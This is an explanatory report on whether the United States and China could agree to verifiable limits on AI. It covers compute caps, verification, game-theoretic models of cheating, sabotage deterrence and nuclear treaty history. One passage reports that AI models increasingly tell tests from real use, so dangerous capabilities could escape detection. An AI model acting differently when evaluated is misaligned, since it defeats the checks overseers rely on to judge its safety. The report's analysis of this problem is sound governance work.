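# Verifiable arms control for AI and the refusal of leading powers to negotiate binding limits

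## What a verifiable limit on AI would restrict and what it would have to prove

Arms control is when states agree to restrict their own weapons, such as how many they may hold or what they may test. In the START I treaty of 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union each agreed to deploy no more than 6,000 nuclear warheads. Researchers and some officials now ask whether states could limit advanced artificial intelligence in a similar way and check each other's compliance.

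The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far agreed to talk, but neither has accepted a limit on how capable its AI systems may become or on the computing power that goes into them. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*). After a further meeting in November, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. That understanding was oral and appeared in no written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* ("SI", for "super intelligence",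 is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI).

A binding limit, a restriction that a state accepts as a legal obligation, is missing. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 set one when it capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. A confidence-building measure is a voluntary step that reduces misunderstanding without restricting capabilities. The incident channel is an example, and in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, former US National Security Council official Chris McGuire said the dialogue could serve the same purpose.

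Verification means checking whether another party is keeping to an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does this when it checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the agency as a possible guide for AI. A state can do part of the checking from outside, without the other side's consent, using what diplomats call national technical means, typically satellites that photograph missile silos. On-site inspections are visits to a facility under agreed rules, and START I led to hundreds of them in its first few years.

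AI is hard to limit partly because it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses, like the semiconductors that Western states kept from the communist bloc during the Cold War. Any agreement also has to account for breakout, which means leaving or violating it fast enough to gain an advantage before others can respond. A state with a large stock of AI chips could expel the inspectors and start a forbidden project the next day, while a state without chips would first have to build or buy them.

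### How an AI system is made, and where a limit could take hold

Today's general-purpose AI systems are neural networks, layers of simple processing units joined by connections whose strengths are numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes training as the process that adjusts the weights after each mistake, over very large datasets, until the model performs well. Nobody writes the weights by hand or can tell from reading them what the finished model will be able to do.

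Training a leading AI model takes a great deal of computing power, or compute. Developers use thousands of specialised chips, usually wired together in data centres, and measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations it performs. A long first run on general data (pre-training) gives the model its broad abilities, and shorter runs afterwards (post-training) refine them. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model to answer a question or carry out a task is called inference, and most chips that can do inference can also do training.

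A limit could apply at almost any stage, from the chip factory and the data centre to the training run, the tests before release, and the use of the model afterwards. Early limits have a large advantage because a rule that stops a training run acts before there is a model to copy. A trained model is a file of weights that anyone who holds it can copy, and once a developer has published the weights, no one can recall them.

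### Limits on compute and limits on capabilities

Proposals fall into two groups. Limits on compute include caps on the FLOP used in a training run, registers of chips, and rules on how large a data centre may grow without inspection. Limits on capabilities or conduct restrict what an AI system may be able to do, or what its developer may do with it. One example is a ban on systems that improve themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out several hypothetical rules of this second kind: compulsory tests of whether a model makes weapons of mass destruction easier to obtain, a halt to development while a model poses unmanageable risks, and restrictions on frontier models specialised for military purposes.

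A limit on capabilities would address what people fear about AI, but capabilities are hard to measure. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would prefer such a limit, but they propose limiting compute instead because no one can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training it. Tests after training happen only once the model exists, and they are not yet dependable. MIRI's *Summary* of verification methods judged in 2026 that capabilities were still advancing faster than evaluators' ability to test them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go undetected.

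Compute is easier to get hold of. It is a physical asset, and for that reason Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, consider it easier to control than data or algorithms, the other main inputs to AI. Baker and colleagues compare it with electricity, which has too many other uses to be a good thing to count, and with algorithms, which take up almost no space. Chips also come from very few suppliers. Scher and colleagues report that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips and that TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has around 90 per cent of the market for fabricating the most advanced processors. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that such fabrication requires. (China has an emerging supply chain of its own, so the bottleneck is not complete.)

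A FLOP count is only a rough proxy for danger. Better algorithms and extra compute at the time of use let a developer get more capability out of the same training run, so a fixed cap becomes less effective over time.

### One draft agreement in figures

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably kill everyone if anyone built it under present conditions. Their draft is therefore among the more severe proposals, and it is useful here because it gives specific numbers.

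| What the draft counts | Threshold | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| A post-training run, including any further training of a model that predates the agreement | Above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |
| A training run | Above 10²² FLOP, up to the ban | Advance report, approval by inspectors, monitoring |
| A training run | Below 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
| A cluster of chips | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Declared facility open to inspection; entry on a register within 120 days |

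The limits on chips are counted in H100s, an Nvidia chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, running at half their peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. At that rate, the owner of a small unregistered cluster could cross the reporting line of 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, but would need two years to complete a banned run of 10²⁴ FLOP. On the same assumptions, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would complete a banned run in about twelve days, so the whole scheme depends on finding the chips.

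The ban is strict by the standards of existing models. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, among them the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10²⁴. They set the limit low to leave a margin for better algorithms. They also borrow from the other family of limits by forbidding research that would make training much more efficient or produce much more capable general systems, since a cap on compute alone would let developers keep advancing through software.

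The draft mostly does not restrict inference with existing models, apart from checks that it really is inference. The reason, as judged in August 2025, was that existing models did not obviously seem capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence by much. Models have become far stronger since then. If a model can do substantial AI research, the agreement would have to control its use as well as its training, which Scher and colleagues expect to require more invasive measures. They also accept that the political will for such an agreement does not exist, and propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building.

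### Four questions for a verifier

Suppose a state has signed an agreement like this and declared its data centres and what they do. The party whose computing is examined is the prover, and the party that examines it is the verifier. Starting from a framework that the International Atomic Energy Agency uses, Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's job into four questions.

- Is the declared work what really ran? An operator might report that a cluster spent March answering users' questions when it spent March training a new model.
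- Does the declared work obey the rules? A report can be perfectly honest and still describe a violation, such as a model that went into wide use without a required test.
- Is there undeclared work on known chips? Every entry in the operator's log may be true while the log leaves out the nights and weekends.
- Are there undeclared chips? These could sit in a secret data centre, in an unmarked hall of a known one, or in many small clusters that work together.

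A good answer to one question does not make up for a bad answer to another. A state that wants to cheat will choose the route on which it is least likely to get caught, so the chance of catching it is roughly the lowest of the four chances. If a regime would detect a false log, a forbidden run or a diverted chip 95 per cent of the time, but a secret data centre only 30 per cent of the time, its real strength is about 30 per cent. (Baker and colleagues add a complication: a cheat could spread small violations over several routes at once. They suggest stricter thresholds as a buffer.)

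The number of questions a verifier must answer depends on what the state has promised. If a state promises only to run an agreed test on a particular model, the verifier needs to know that the test was genuine and that the model passed. If the state promises that nobody on its territory will train a model using more than 10²⁴ FLOP, the verifier needs all four answers, and the last is a claim that something does not exist.

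Satellites and intelligence services can help find undeclared data centres, but they reveal little about what a known data centre is computing. Harack and colleagues therefore put most of their hope in cooperative checks, in which the party proving its compliance takes an active part. These checks face a transparency-security trade-off. Access good enough to show compliance may also expose secrets that a rival can exploit, because weights, training data and military applications all pass through the same chips.

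Harack and colleagues conclude that states could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort. They are much less hopeful about AI in weapons and other mobile devices. Scher and colleagues think a halt could start sooner. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because their draft makes up for the missing technology by stationing inspectors permanently on the premises and having operators switch off any chips whose use the inspectors cannot check. The difficulty then becomes political rather than technical, since states would have to accept the intrusion and the lost computing.

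Baker and colleagues also address larger projects than the smallest ones the MIRI draft would ban. They limit their framework to computing that occupies thousands of high-end chips for several months because, they argue, anything smaller would require more precise methods and could intrude on consumer hardware. Two thousand H100s running for two months, at the efficiency assumed above, would perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the level at which the MIRI draft's ban begins. Evidence that states could verify rules on the largest projects would therefore not show that they could verify compliance with this draft.

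### Three forms of refusal

"Refusal to negotiate" can mean three things. A state may decline to open talks. It may join talks but decline a mandate to negotiate a legally binding limit. Or it may accept the idea of a limit but decline the checks that would make the limit credible.

American policy in 2026 moved from the first position towards the second. In May, the policy analyst Aalok Mehta said in the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) that formal discussions with China on AI governance had almost no support among US policymakers. By September Washington had agreed to a dialogue, and President Trump was telling reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

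China also took part in the first round of official talks, in Switzerland in 2024, rather than refusing to talk. Its delegation treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned the conversation to US export controls, according to four people who attended. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, says that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal for limits on a capability as "a trap". This is an American account of Chinese motives, but it is consistent with what the delegation chose to talk about.

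Talks between the United States and China have not advanced far enough for either to refuse inspections. Under the MIRI draft, an American company could not begin a training run above 10²² FLOP, the amount of computation sixteen chips can do in a week, until a Chinese inspector in the building had approved it in writing. A Chinese company would need the same approval from an American inspector. A government could sincerely want a cap and still be unwilling to accept these inspections.

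Better verification could persuade a state that wants a limit but fears cheating or espionage. It would do much less to persuade a state that expects to win the race, and the reason Trump gave in September for refusing was that the United States was "leading China by a lot". A government can also complain about inspections when its real objection is to the limit itself.

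## Formal theories of why rivals rarely agree to limits

Arms races are expensive and often do little to change the balance of power. If two rivals both double their missile forces, neither gains an advantage and both are poorer. They could have saved the money by agreeing not to expand, yet states have seldom made such agreements. In 2016 the world spent about $2.7 trillion on its armed forces, with few agreed limits.

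In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that states refuse the inspections that would make limits verifiable because of a transparency-security trade-off, in which a rival could use what its inspectors learn in a war or an arms race. The usual explanation for the rarity of arms control is that each side fears the other will cheat in secret. Coe and Vaynman think this explanation is incomplete, because a state that wants to prove its compliance can let inspectors in, and with enough access neither side needs to trust the other.

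### A model with a floor and a ceiling

In the model, two states, A and B, repeatedly divide something both want, such as territory or influence. B can arm, and A can watch and respond. Each round runs as follows.

1. A either offers B a share or takes a costly step against B, which could be war, limited strikes, sanctions or an arms build-up of its own.
2. B decides whether to open itself to monitoring, and whether to accept the offer.
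3. If B accepts, it decides in secret whether to invest in new weapons. The investment costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Everyone learns of a success at once.
4. A receives a signal. If B invested, the signal reveals it with probability τ, which is higher when B is open. A can miss an investment but never gets a false alarm.

A newly armed B can demand a bigger share, so without a deal B invests, and A either puts up with it or responds. In a deal, A pays B for restraint with a more generous share for as long as A sees no cheating. B will not cheat in secret if

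δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

Here S is what the two sides save by avoiding arms and conflict, W is what B could get from a conflict once armed, V is what B gets if the deal collapses, and δ discounts the future. The right-hand side is B's temptation to arm, the expected benefit of the new weapons minus their cost. The left-hand side is the reward B would forfeit, multiplied by the chance that A discovers the weapons programme, either because it succeeds and becomes obvious or because monitoring catches it first.

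If spies and satellites make τ high enough, the two states can have a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, B has to admit inspectors. A could then use what it learns to attack or out-arm B, and B could expel the inspectors and arm openly, so the deal has to offer each side at least as much as it could get by doing so. The minimum level of monitoring therefore depends on how tempted B is to cheat, and the maximum depends on how much inspections expose. If the minimum is above the maximum, no level of inspection can make a deal work.

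In Coe and Vaynman's model, temptation alone never rules out a deal. If inspections leaked no secrets, the two sides could always find an agreement that both preferred, even if B could quickly build a decisive weapon and A could respond only slowly. Monitoring could then be perfect, so A would learn of any cheating immediately and could respond as fast as it would have without a deal. A would therefore lose nothing by signing. By this reasoning, a deal on AI is ruled out only if the prize is large and inspections are also dangerous, whereas people often argue that the size of the prize is enough.

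### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation shows how likely detection must be to deter cheating. Suppose a state gets 0 from complying, gains G from an undetected violation, and loses L from a detected one. If the probability of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is (1 − p)G − pL. Cheating is worse than complying only when p is greater than G/(G + L).

| Gain if undetected (G) | Loss if detected (L) | Detection probability needed |
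|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | above 20% |
| 100 | 40 | above 71% |
| 1,000 | 40 | above 96% |
| 100 | 122 | above 45% |

Suppose one country could accept inspections that would catch at most 60 per cent of violations on its territory, and its rival at most 45 per cent, because anything more would expose too many secrets. When G is 100 and L is 40, both need to face a 71 per cent chance of detection, which neither can tolerate, so they could not agree on a limit even if both sincerely wanted one. When G is 10 and L is still 40, any chance of detection between 20 and 45 per cent suits both, and if satellites alone provided 25 per cent, the two countries would not need inspectors.

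The sum also shows what could rescue a failed deal. Tripling the penalty, from 40 to about 122, brings the floor down to 45 per cent. An inspection method that gives away fewer secrets raises the ceiling. A narrower limit, on something less valuable to cheat on, reduces G. (Here p is the chance of detection on the cheater's best route.)

### Iraq, the interwar powers and the superpowers

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three arms races. In one, Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. These were mostly inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and the sites of the Special Security Office, which both hid weapons work and protected Saddam. The United States was helping his domestic opponents at the time, and the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. On captured tapes, Saddam and senior officials discuss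 whether giving in to the inspectors would endanger the regime. Officials in Washington took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003.

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so espionage and press reports were enough to monitor construction. But a state could quickly turn conscripts and commercial aircraft to military use, and a rival could hardly tell the difference beforehand. Inspectors could have checked, as the Allies knew from supervising defeated Germany. Britain refused to admit inspectors because some of its stocks of war material were dangerously low, and the Admiralty thought this tolerable only while other countries did not know.

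Cold War talks on freezing missile forces failed in 1964, but similar talks succeeded a few years later, once satellites could monitor the missiles. For mobile intermediate-range missiles, which were harder to see from above, the United States first proposed inspections at any place and any time, then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The two sides reached a deal after negotiators had narrowed inspectors' access and the Americans had devised a factory sensor that could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of other missiles.

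These cases carry some weight, since the three arms races account for almost 40 per cent of all military spending in the past two centuries. But Coe and Vaynman chose the cases, and much of the evidence is what officials wrote while arguing about inspections. An official who dislikes a limit has good reason to talk about secrets, even if secrecy is not the real objection. The Iraqi tapes are better evidence, because Saddam was not speaking for an audience.

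A competing explanation is that American leaders wanted superiority and only liked limits that favoured them. Coe and Vaynman reply that a state seeking superiority should still want to get it as cheaply as possible. That reply is fair for missiles, which earn nothing, but much weaker for AI, where the same spending may also make a country richer.

They name three things that should make agreements easier. A trusted third party could inspect and report only whether a state complied, although the Iraqi case shows why a state might fear that its enemy had infiltrated the inspectors. Better sensors could reduce the need for inspections. Open societies are easier to watch from outside and have fewer secrets to lose, which helps more with the United States than with China.

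### Which technologies are hardest to limit

Almost every weapon is related to some civilian technology, so calling a technology "dual-use" explains little by itself. In 2023 Vaynman and another political scientist, Tristan Volpe, divided the concept into distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical properties, whether the military and civilian versions share a production process, how states deploy it, and how fast they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely and deeply the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology.

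A verifier needs more access to be confident of compliance when a technology's military and civilian uses look alike. If a technology is in use everywhere, the inspected state will accept less access, because inspectors would see more that has nothing to do with the agreement.

Vaynman and Volpe then used explicit rules to compile a list of 24 technologies with which modern states have armed themselves. For each one, they wrote a case study, rated both properties as high or low, and examined the problems states had faced in designing agreements.

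| | Narrow use (low integration) | Use everywhere (high integration) |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Few obstacles: long-range ballistic missiles | Inspections expose a lot, but verifiers need fewer of them: aircraft, naval vessels |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Verifiers need intrusive inspections, but these expose less: nuclear technology | "Dead zone", with almost no agreements: drones, cyber weapons, space systems |

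Vaynman and Volpe covered the whole list, so they can't be accused of choosing convenient treaties. But 24 cases split across four categories is a small sample, and anyone who rates a technology's history already knows how the negotiations ended, which could influence the ratings. Vaynman and Volpe claim only that technology matters when other things are equal.

AI in general belongs in the dead zone. Banks and armies use the same chips and often the same models, and converting a model from one use to the other may take only new instructions or a short additional training run. Integration is high and rising, so the prospects for agreeing to limits are getting worse.

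The prospects for a verifiable limit look better if it covers something narrower. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, which a verifier can check at a few large plants, with a ban on turning that material into weapons, which might require access to many military bases. A very large training cluster is more like the plants than the bases. A cap on training compute also applies to both military and civilian work, so the verifier has to measure how much compute is used rather than judge what it is for.

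Coe and Vaynman mention that the interwar powers could have made army limits easier to check by banning all mechanised vehicles, including tractors and lorries, but that the loss to the civilian economy might have been too great. They say their model does not cover bargains of this kind, which make checking easier by restricting civilian technology. A strict compute cap is such a bargain. It also would not reduce integration, so the data centres that inspectors entered would still hold the secrets of many companies and agencies.

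In a 2026 book, Vaynman treats domestic political change as an opening for agreements between adversaries. The Soviet Union's change of position on intermediate-range missiles illustrates this. The missiles and factories were the same as before, but a new leadership in Moscow had decided that the military objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country. How much inspection a state will accept depends partly on what its leaders believe, so a change of leadership can raise that limit and presumably lower it too.

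### A pause that wears out

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Li Gan (2026) applies this kind of reasoning to AI and accounts for timing. In the model, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop advancing their AI while continuing safety research, but either can secretly keep advancing it. Monitoring detects violations at random, at a rate that depends on the two countries' spending on it. If it detects one early enough, the other country can restart in time.

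| Outcome for a country | Payoff |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and gets away with it | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the other advances | 0.6 |

A country gains 0.7 over compliance if it cheats successfully and loses 1.5 if it is caught, because both countries then go back to racing. The inequality above therefore gives a minimum detection probability of 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent. This is surprisingly low for a contest over control of the future, and it is low because the example assumes that racing is awful for everyone, with a 40 per cent chance of catastrophe. Detection at this rate is enough to deter cheating, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time, so a cautious government would want a much higher rate.

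In the model, the pause has a time limit because both countries keep accumulating compute, so the longer it lasts, the faster a cheater could close the same gap. At the start, a follower that secretly resumed work would need 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. After one year of pause it would need 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7. Monitoring therefore has to find violations more quickly, which costs more, and after 18.9 months it costs more than the agreement is worth. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this limit to 31.8 months, while doubling it rules out the agreement from the first day.

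Closely matched rivals have even less time. A follower with as much compute as the leader but six months behind would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

The dates themselves deserve little trust. Gan calls the payoffs illustrative and says there is no evidence for choosing two of the values behind them, how much a country values survival and how much it values control. The calibration is also awkward because a follower that secretly overtook the paused leader would still reach the final milestone second, after the leader restarted on schedule. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

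The two models also include different drawbacks of monitoring. Gan includes its financial cost but not the secrets it exposes, while Coe and Vaynman include the exposure of secrets but treat the financial cost as negligible. A model that included both would leave less room for agreement than either does.

No model of this kind can predict that states will sign. In Gan's game, mutual racing remains a stable outcome even when a pause is possible, and the model does not determine which will occur. *IAEA Solution* (2022) had already criticized many models of technology races for assuming a fixed finish line, whereas real arms competition lasts for an unknown time that depends on what the competitors do. Such models cannot show whether the threat of renewed racing would sustain an agreement over the years.

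### What the prize does to the leader and the follower

The arguments so far all depend on payoffs, which the governments concerned may see very differently in AI. A RAND report models the decision to accelerate as a trade-off between the *perceived* benefits of moving first and the *perceived* risks.

The largest imaginable prize is what *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls a strategic monopoly, in which one state gains so much from superintelligence that nuclear deterrence stops working and its rivals depend on its goodwill. In the simple inequality, this makes G enormous and lowers L, because nobody can punish a state that already has the monopoly. Detection would therefore have to be nearly certain and come before any state gained it.

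Other researchers doubt that the prize for winning is so large. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that building artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people across most tasks, would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. The risk of catastrophe also makes winning less valuable. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a race between two blocs in which the first to defect from an agreement improves its chance of winning, but both lose the safety the agreement provided. On this view, the more an agreement reduces the risk of catastrophe, the more stable it is, and its designers must find the terms under which the first defector gains least.

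A leading country that expects to stay ahead may see nothing to gain from a deal, however good the verification. In Gan's example, each country gains 1.5 from a mutual pause, with 0.9 coming from a lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from savings on development. A government that thinks racing is no more dangerous than pausing would not count the 0.9. If it also regards AI spending as an investment that pays for itself, it would not count the 0.6 either, and the gain falls to zero. Coe and Vaynman's theory does not explain this kind of refusal, because they assume that arming is a waste.

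ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* concludes that the United States could slow down alone without necessarily losing its lead. It estimates that China is six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work closely. Chinese developers save effort by copying what has already succeeded, so an American slowdown leaves them less to copy. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) argues that a unilateral slowdown does not work.

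The disagreement may be partly about duration and degree. In Gan's calibration, a leader that stops completely keeps its lead for 12 months and then loses it. A milder or shorter slowdown could well be affordable alone, while a pause of several years would need the other side. (Neither estimate is a direct measurement. Gan fits the follower's behaviour to a published scenario.)

A pause would keep the follower behind. Gan assumes that the two countries would share control equally. If the split is 60–40 in the leader's favour and every other number stays the same, Gan's formulas give a required chance of detection of 43 per cent to deter the follower and only 17 per cent to deter the leader. The country with the smaller share has more reason to cheat, so it needs closer inspection, which it is unlikely to welcome.

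### Throttling as a bargaining chip

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) consider a pacing deal, in which the United States and China would both slow their AI development. They argue that China, as the follower, will not agree to a deal that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be prepared to threaten to throttle Chinese AI to encourage a mutual deal. The obvious tools are ones that Washington already has, such as controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment. A credible threat would leave China worse off without a deal, which makes refusing or cheating less attractive. The threat has to meet several conditions.

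*The United States must be able to slow China down.* American companies have more compute, and ChinaTalk's figures suggest that cutting China off from American advances would matter. But NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* reports that Chinese firms can get around the controls by renting the best American chips remotely in South-East Asian data centres. Beijing has also avoided buying some chips that Washington was willing to sell, to develop its own industry. In November 2026 the administration issued a rule against the remote renting, according to GZERO Media's *The Trump-Xi summit can't escape the fallout of Nvidia's spygate*. Tighter controls may work for some years, but they also give China more reason to build what it cannot buy, so the threat to slow China down probably weakens over time.

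The requirement that China not be able to retaliate as hard looks like the weakest point. China can restrict exports of rare earths, which American weapons makers need, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told NDTV that the American AI boom relies on many data-centre components from China. According to GZERO Media, Chinese retaliation in the 2025 trade war was effective and Trump backed down.

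*China must believe that the pressure would stop after a deal.* This conflicts with another American aim, which is to stay ahead of China. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has called for slower development and also for democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible". If the controls are meant to keep China behind for good, Washington cannot convincingly offer to lift them.

Even if all this held and throttling brought China to negotiate, it would not make inspections any safer for China. Iraq is a discouraging example. Saddam feared the inspectors because the United States was hostile to his regime, applying heavy sanctions and backing its opponents.

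Goldstein and Salib (2025) had earlier made a gentler proposal in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, suggesting that the two countries jointly back the world's best AI laboratory. This would address the fear of permanent second place by giving both countries a share of the benefits, but it would require much closer cooperation than an inspected pause.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that states will keep a voluntary moratorium. Militaries want the capabilities it would forbid, and without verification each side would suspect the other and keep developing them. They expect restraint to come instead from mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), a term modeled on nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state close to superintelligence would endanger its rivals whether it kept control of the system or lost it, so its rivals would sabotage the project. Since every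 state can foresee this, they expect that none will try to build superintelligence.

The sabotage could escalate from spying to covertly corrupting training runs, then to open cyberattacks on cooling and power systems, and finally to missile strikes on data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues consider sabotage fairly easy compared with defending against it, because burying a giant data centre would add years of construction and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. They say MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers and needs no treaty.

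In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney breaks the argument into three premises, with the United States as the state that races and China as the one that sabotages. Delaney assigns each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises hold.

| Premise | Delaney's probability | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence | about 70% | Nuclear weapons would be hard to neutralise, and a few dozen surviving warheads might still deter |
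| China responds with attacks that delay American AI by at least six months | about 60% | China may fear escalation, or expect to catch up by copying |
| The United States backs down instead of risking a world war | about 60% | Hardliners may prevail, or Washington may think China is bluffing |

Multiplying these probabilities gives about 25 per cent, so the whole chain is unlikely even though each step is more likely than not. The figures are one researcher's judgement, but the arithmetic is a useful check on the claim that MAIM is the default.

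Another difficulty is that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but AI progress is gradual, so a state could add a little compute every month and never cross an obvious line. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists clear, monitorable red lines among the requirements for this kind of deterrence. Delaney partly answers this problem. He argues that vague threats can also deter, and that a campaign starting with small cyberattacks would show where the line is before anyone fired a missile.

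The regime also needs security at AI companies to be strong enough to stop terrorists and criminals from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival governments to watch and sabotage the projects. If companies also kept rival governments out, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes as dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the balance must be maintained, and suggest formal understandings not to fortify data centres.

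Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the threat of sabotage under MAIM gives states leverage to demand inspections, and gives the threatened state a reason to allow them, so that its rivals do not attack a harmless data centre by mistake. But an inspector who has seen the cooling plant, the power supply and the software knows how to disable the site. In Coe and Vaynman's framework, a rival that is ready to use sabotage gains more from every visit, which reduces how much inspection a state can safely accept. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether the state is complying, though they call this idea speculative.

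Without such a method, the standoff might not last. Delaney points out that a state could still attempt a secret breakout, and that if neither side can confirm that the other is holding back, each is under pressure to defect first.

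## Past arms control regimes and how far their lessons carry over to AI

Rivals have kept verified limits on dangerous technologies, in some cases for decades. The United States and the Soviet Union (later Russia) limited their long-range nuclear forces under a series of agreements from 1972 to February 2026. Almost every state without nuclear weapons lets international inspectors measure its nuclear material, and a worldwide ban on chemical weapons opens private chemical plants to inspection. Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships without inspectors.

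### Counting missiles, from SALT to New START

The first US-Soviet agreements, from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), relied on national technical means alone because the Soviet Union feared that inspectors would spy. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) traces how verification expanded after that.

| Agreement | What it limited | How each side checked |
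|---|---|---|
| SALT I interim agreement (1972) | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites and other national technical means |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972) | Missile defences | The same |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty (1987) | All ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, down to zero | Declarations, inspections, permanent monitors at factory gates |
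| START I (1991) | Long-range missiles and bombers, and the warheads attributed to them | Declarations, inspections, factory monitors, shared test-flight data |
| Moscow Treaty (2002) | Deployed warheads | No checks of its own |
| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers; 800 launchers in all | Declarations and up to 18 inspections a year |

Satellites could count missile silos but not the warheads on each missile, so SALT I limited launchers. Both superpowers then fitted several warheads to each missile, and their arsenals kept growing. START I assigned a number of warheads to each type of missile, so counting missiles gave an upper limit on warheads. New START let inspectors check the actual number, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. The host country opened the front of a missile and put a soft cover over the warheads,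 so inspectors could count them without learning their design.

The INF Treaty required closer monitoring. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reports that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a Hercules plant in Utah. Both teams stayed outside the factories and examined only what was large enough to hold a banned missile. New START dropped this permanent monitoring, reportedly because it was expensive and not very useful.

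The Soviet Union violated the ABM Treaty by building a radar at Krasnoyarsk, and it violated the 1979 SALT II agreement by developing a new missile and encrypting test data. Many people in Washington wanted to withdraw. *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy* (Egel and Vaynman, 2021) points out that neither agreement collapsed and that the two sides concluded the INF Treaty while these violations were still unresolved. But twenty-six years after the INF Treaty entered into force, the United States accused Russia of secretly testing a banned missile, and the United States later withdrew.

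Inspections under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. By February 2023 the United States and Russia had carried out 328 inspections and exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, but the inspections had stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia refused to resume them in 2022 and suspended its participation the next year, citing American support for Ukraine. The United States then had to judge Russian compliance without on-site inspections. It saw no large violation, but reported that Russia may have exceeded the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The End of New START* adds that the United States could not confirm in three consecutive reports that Russia was keeping to that limit. Satellites could still rule out a massive build-up, but inspectors were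 no longer counting the warheads on individual missiles.

The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to its numerical limits for another year, without verification. President Trump did not take up the offer and wanted a new treaty that included China. China's arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). China refuses to join negotiations on nuclear reductions because its arsenal is still much smaller than those of the United States and Russia.

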